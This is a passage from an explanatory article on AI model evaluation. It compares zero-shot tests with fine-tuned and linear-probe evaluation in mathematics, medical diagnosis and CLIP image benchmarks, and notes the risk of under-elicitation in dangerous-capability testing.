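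The second stage can work because a model's most common answer will usually be right if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. On MATH500, changing the question used in the first stage moved the final accuracy by less than one point. On GSM8K, testing one small model this way took 6.6 times as long as testing it directly, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning.

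Wang and Heckel applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to improve reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model had gone through the two stages, the lead almost vanished, except that the versions trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage.

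The 27-point figure is less reliable than it looks because Wang and Heckel took the direct scores from earlier papers and measured the later scores themselves. In a similar comparison, a base Llama model rose from a published 0.6% on MATH500 to 40.5% after the two stages, while the fine-tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Extra training shouldn't normally make a model worse, so some of the change probably comes from differences in how researchers ran the tests. The published 0.6% must be largely due to the base model not giving answers in the expected form.

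Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity with the task. But their second stage is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, as was some of the fine-tuning they were evaluating, so the base model may have caught up because it received a short course of similar training. In that case, the gains were easy to obtain but could still involve reasoning.

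### Diagnosing patients from hospital records

Unlike the mathematics problems, Wang and Heckel's medical test is a classification task. In MIMIC-CDM, the task is to diagnose one of four conditions from a patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports. The benchmark has no training split, and making one would require doctors to label more cases. Wang and Heckel used one labelled case of each condition for the first stage, so the whole procedure needed four labels.

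| Model | Direct test | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 21.9% | 42.3% |
| MedGemma-3-4B | 69.4% | 86% |

Guessing would score 25%, so Gemma-3-1B looked useless in the direct test. After training, two small Qwen3 models were about as accurate as human doctors. That comparison is uneven because the models were trained on the test cases themselves, while the doctors presumably had not practised on them.

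The labelled cases were essential for at least one model. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, and its accuracy averaged over the four conditions was exactly 25%. Majority voting rewards answers that agree with each other, so a model that always gives the same answer gets the full reward.

This method departs from zero-shot evaluation by using a few labels and changing the model's weights. The size of the improvement suggests that testing a small model without training it first can seriously underestimate its ability on an unfamiliar task. The improvement doesn't show how the trained models would do on records from another source, where the notes and test reports might look different.

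### Whether equal training brings back dataset bias

The original objection to fine-tuned evaluation still applies when every model gets the same training. Zhang and colleagues train each model on the benchmark's training split, so all of them can learn patterns that hold only in that dataset. One of the datasets is MNLI, on which earlier models scored well while relying on faulty rules about sentence structure.

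This affects comparisons between models only if some exploit the patterns more than others. If each gains 5 points, as in the made-up example, the ranking stays the same. Nobody has shown that the gains are equal, though. A model that is worse at the task can gain more from a shortcut, so training every model on the task could hide differences that would reappear on other data.

Wang and Heckel also checked whether their method overfits to the test questions. They split MATH500 at random into halves of 250 problems, trained 11 models on one half, and tested them on both. Scores on the two halves were almost identical, so the models had not merely memorised answers to particular questions.

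The split-half check doesn't address dataset bias, because both halves come from the same source. Testing the trained models on problems from a different source would have been more informative. Wang and Heckel also set the second stage's learning rate in this check to a fifth of the value used in their main mathematics experiments, so the main experiments had more opportunity to overfit.

The objection applies less to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' procedure for MMLU. Their training questions came from other multiple-choice benchmarks. According to Wang and Heckel, these questions are largely reading comprehension, while MMLU tests knowledge. This is close to Linzen's recommendation to let models learn the task from a separate dataset. The training removed most of the difference in familiarity without giving the models a chance to learn MMLU's own patterns.

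### How closely zero-shot scores follow linear probes

These disputes would matter less if direct and trained tests usually led to the same conclusions. For CLIP, zero-shot accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 with linear-probe accuracy across datasets, so the probe's accuracy explains about two-thirds of the variation in zero-shot accuracy. The two accuracies usually differed by 10 to 25 points. They were within 3 points of each other on only five datasets, including CIFAR-10 and sets of food and pet photographs, and both methods exceeded 90% on all five.

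That correlation shows that datasets hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It doesn't show whether the two methods would rank models in the same order, which developers need to know when choosing a model.

*DataComp* used zero-shot tests partly so that participants did not have to fine-tune their models. To check this choice, its organisers fitted linear probes on ImageNet to models from their baseline experiments and compared the resulting ranking with the zero-shot ranking. The rank correlation was 0.99 for models trained on subsets of the organisers' own image pool and 1.0 for models trained on outside data.

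Those high figures came from an easy test. The models' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 2.5% to 79.2%, and almost any sensible measure would rank models that different in the same order. The probes also started from the zero-shot classifier's weights, which makes agreement more likely. Above all, the check covered only ImageNet. *DataComp* itself reports that ImageNet accuracy poorly predicts accuracy on some other datasets, and that for a few the correlation is negative.

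Language-model developers have relied on similar checks. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) used zero-shot tests to design BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion weights. They cited a correlation of 0.93 between zero-shot and few-shot performance across GPT-3 models of different sizes. They decided against fine-tuning because it is difficult for such large models and few people were likely to fine-tune BLOOM. The correlation is high partly because larger models do better on both kinds of test.

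More recent work on language models is less reassuring. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found that scores on certain benchmarks did not reliably predict performance after fine-tuning, particularly on tasks that depend on fine points of language. In Zhang and colleagues' study, some base models rose or fell many places in the rankings after training. Zero-shot tests therefore seem adequate for ranking models built in the same way on a familiar task, as in *DataComp*, but risky for models with very different training.

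### What a low zero-shot score shows

For CLIP-style models, there is a simple reason to treat zero-shot accuracy as a lower bound. The zero-shot classifier has the same form as a linear probe, so the weights that the text encoder produces are one of the many sets that a probe could learn. If *A*(*W*) is the accuracy with weights *W*, then

$$A(W_{\text{text}}) \le \max_W A(W)$$

so the best possible probe is at least as accurate as the zero-shot classifier. Fine-tuning the encoder as well allows still more possibilities.

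The zero-shot score is a lower bound on the accuracy that adaptation could reach, but an actual attempt may fall short of it, as CLIP's probes often did with only one or two images per class. The bound also applies only to the same kind of data, and fine-tuning can reduce accuracy on other kinds. If contamination has inflated the zero-shot score, the bound may be too high for new examples.

A high zero-shot score is more informative than a low one, because a score near chance could mean either that the embeddings lack the necessary information or that they contain it but the class names don't lead the model to use it. This ambiguity applies to the five *DataComp* tasks on which every model was close to guessing. Two involved counting objects or judging distances in computer-generated scenes, one was estimating the distance to the nearest car, and two were recognising tumours in images of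 tissue.

Training a probe can help distinguish these explanations. On tissue scans, CLIP did little better than guessing until Singh and colleagues fitted a classifier with labelled examples, so the embeddings must have contained useful information that the zero-shot classifier didn't use. For counting, CLIP's developers reported low accuracy even with a linear probe, so the missing ability probably explains more of the poor result.

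The developers also questioned whether a zero-shot test makes sense for a task like tumour detection. Most people could not identify a tumour in a tissue sample given only the words "tumour" and "healthy tissue", but that would not show they were incapable of learning to do it. People can count without any examples once they hear the question, so a low score on counting is better evidence of a real weakness.

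A language model's near-chance score can be misleading. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models scored no better than chance on MMLU until pre-training reached about 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly the amount used for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. After the models had trained on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose above chance at about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, near the level of a Pythia model with 410 million weights. The ability had seemed to emerge suddenly in large models, but much smaller ones also showed it after this training.

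Underestimating a model is especially risky in tests for dangerous capabilities. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models should minimise "under-elicitation", or testing that fails to bring out what a model can do, using methods such as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. By that standard, a low score on a single direct test does not show that a model lacks a dangerous capability.
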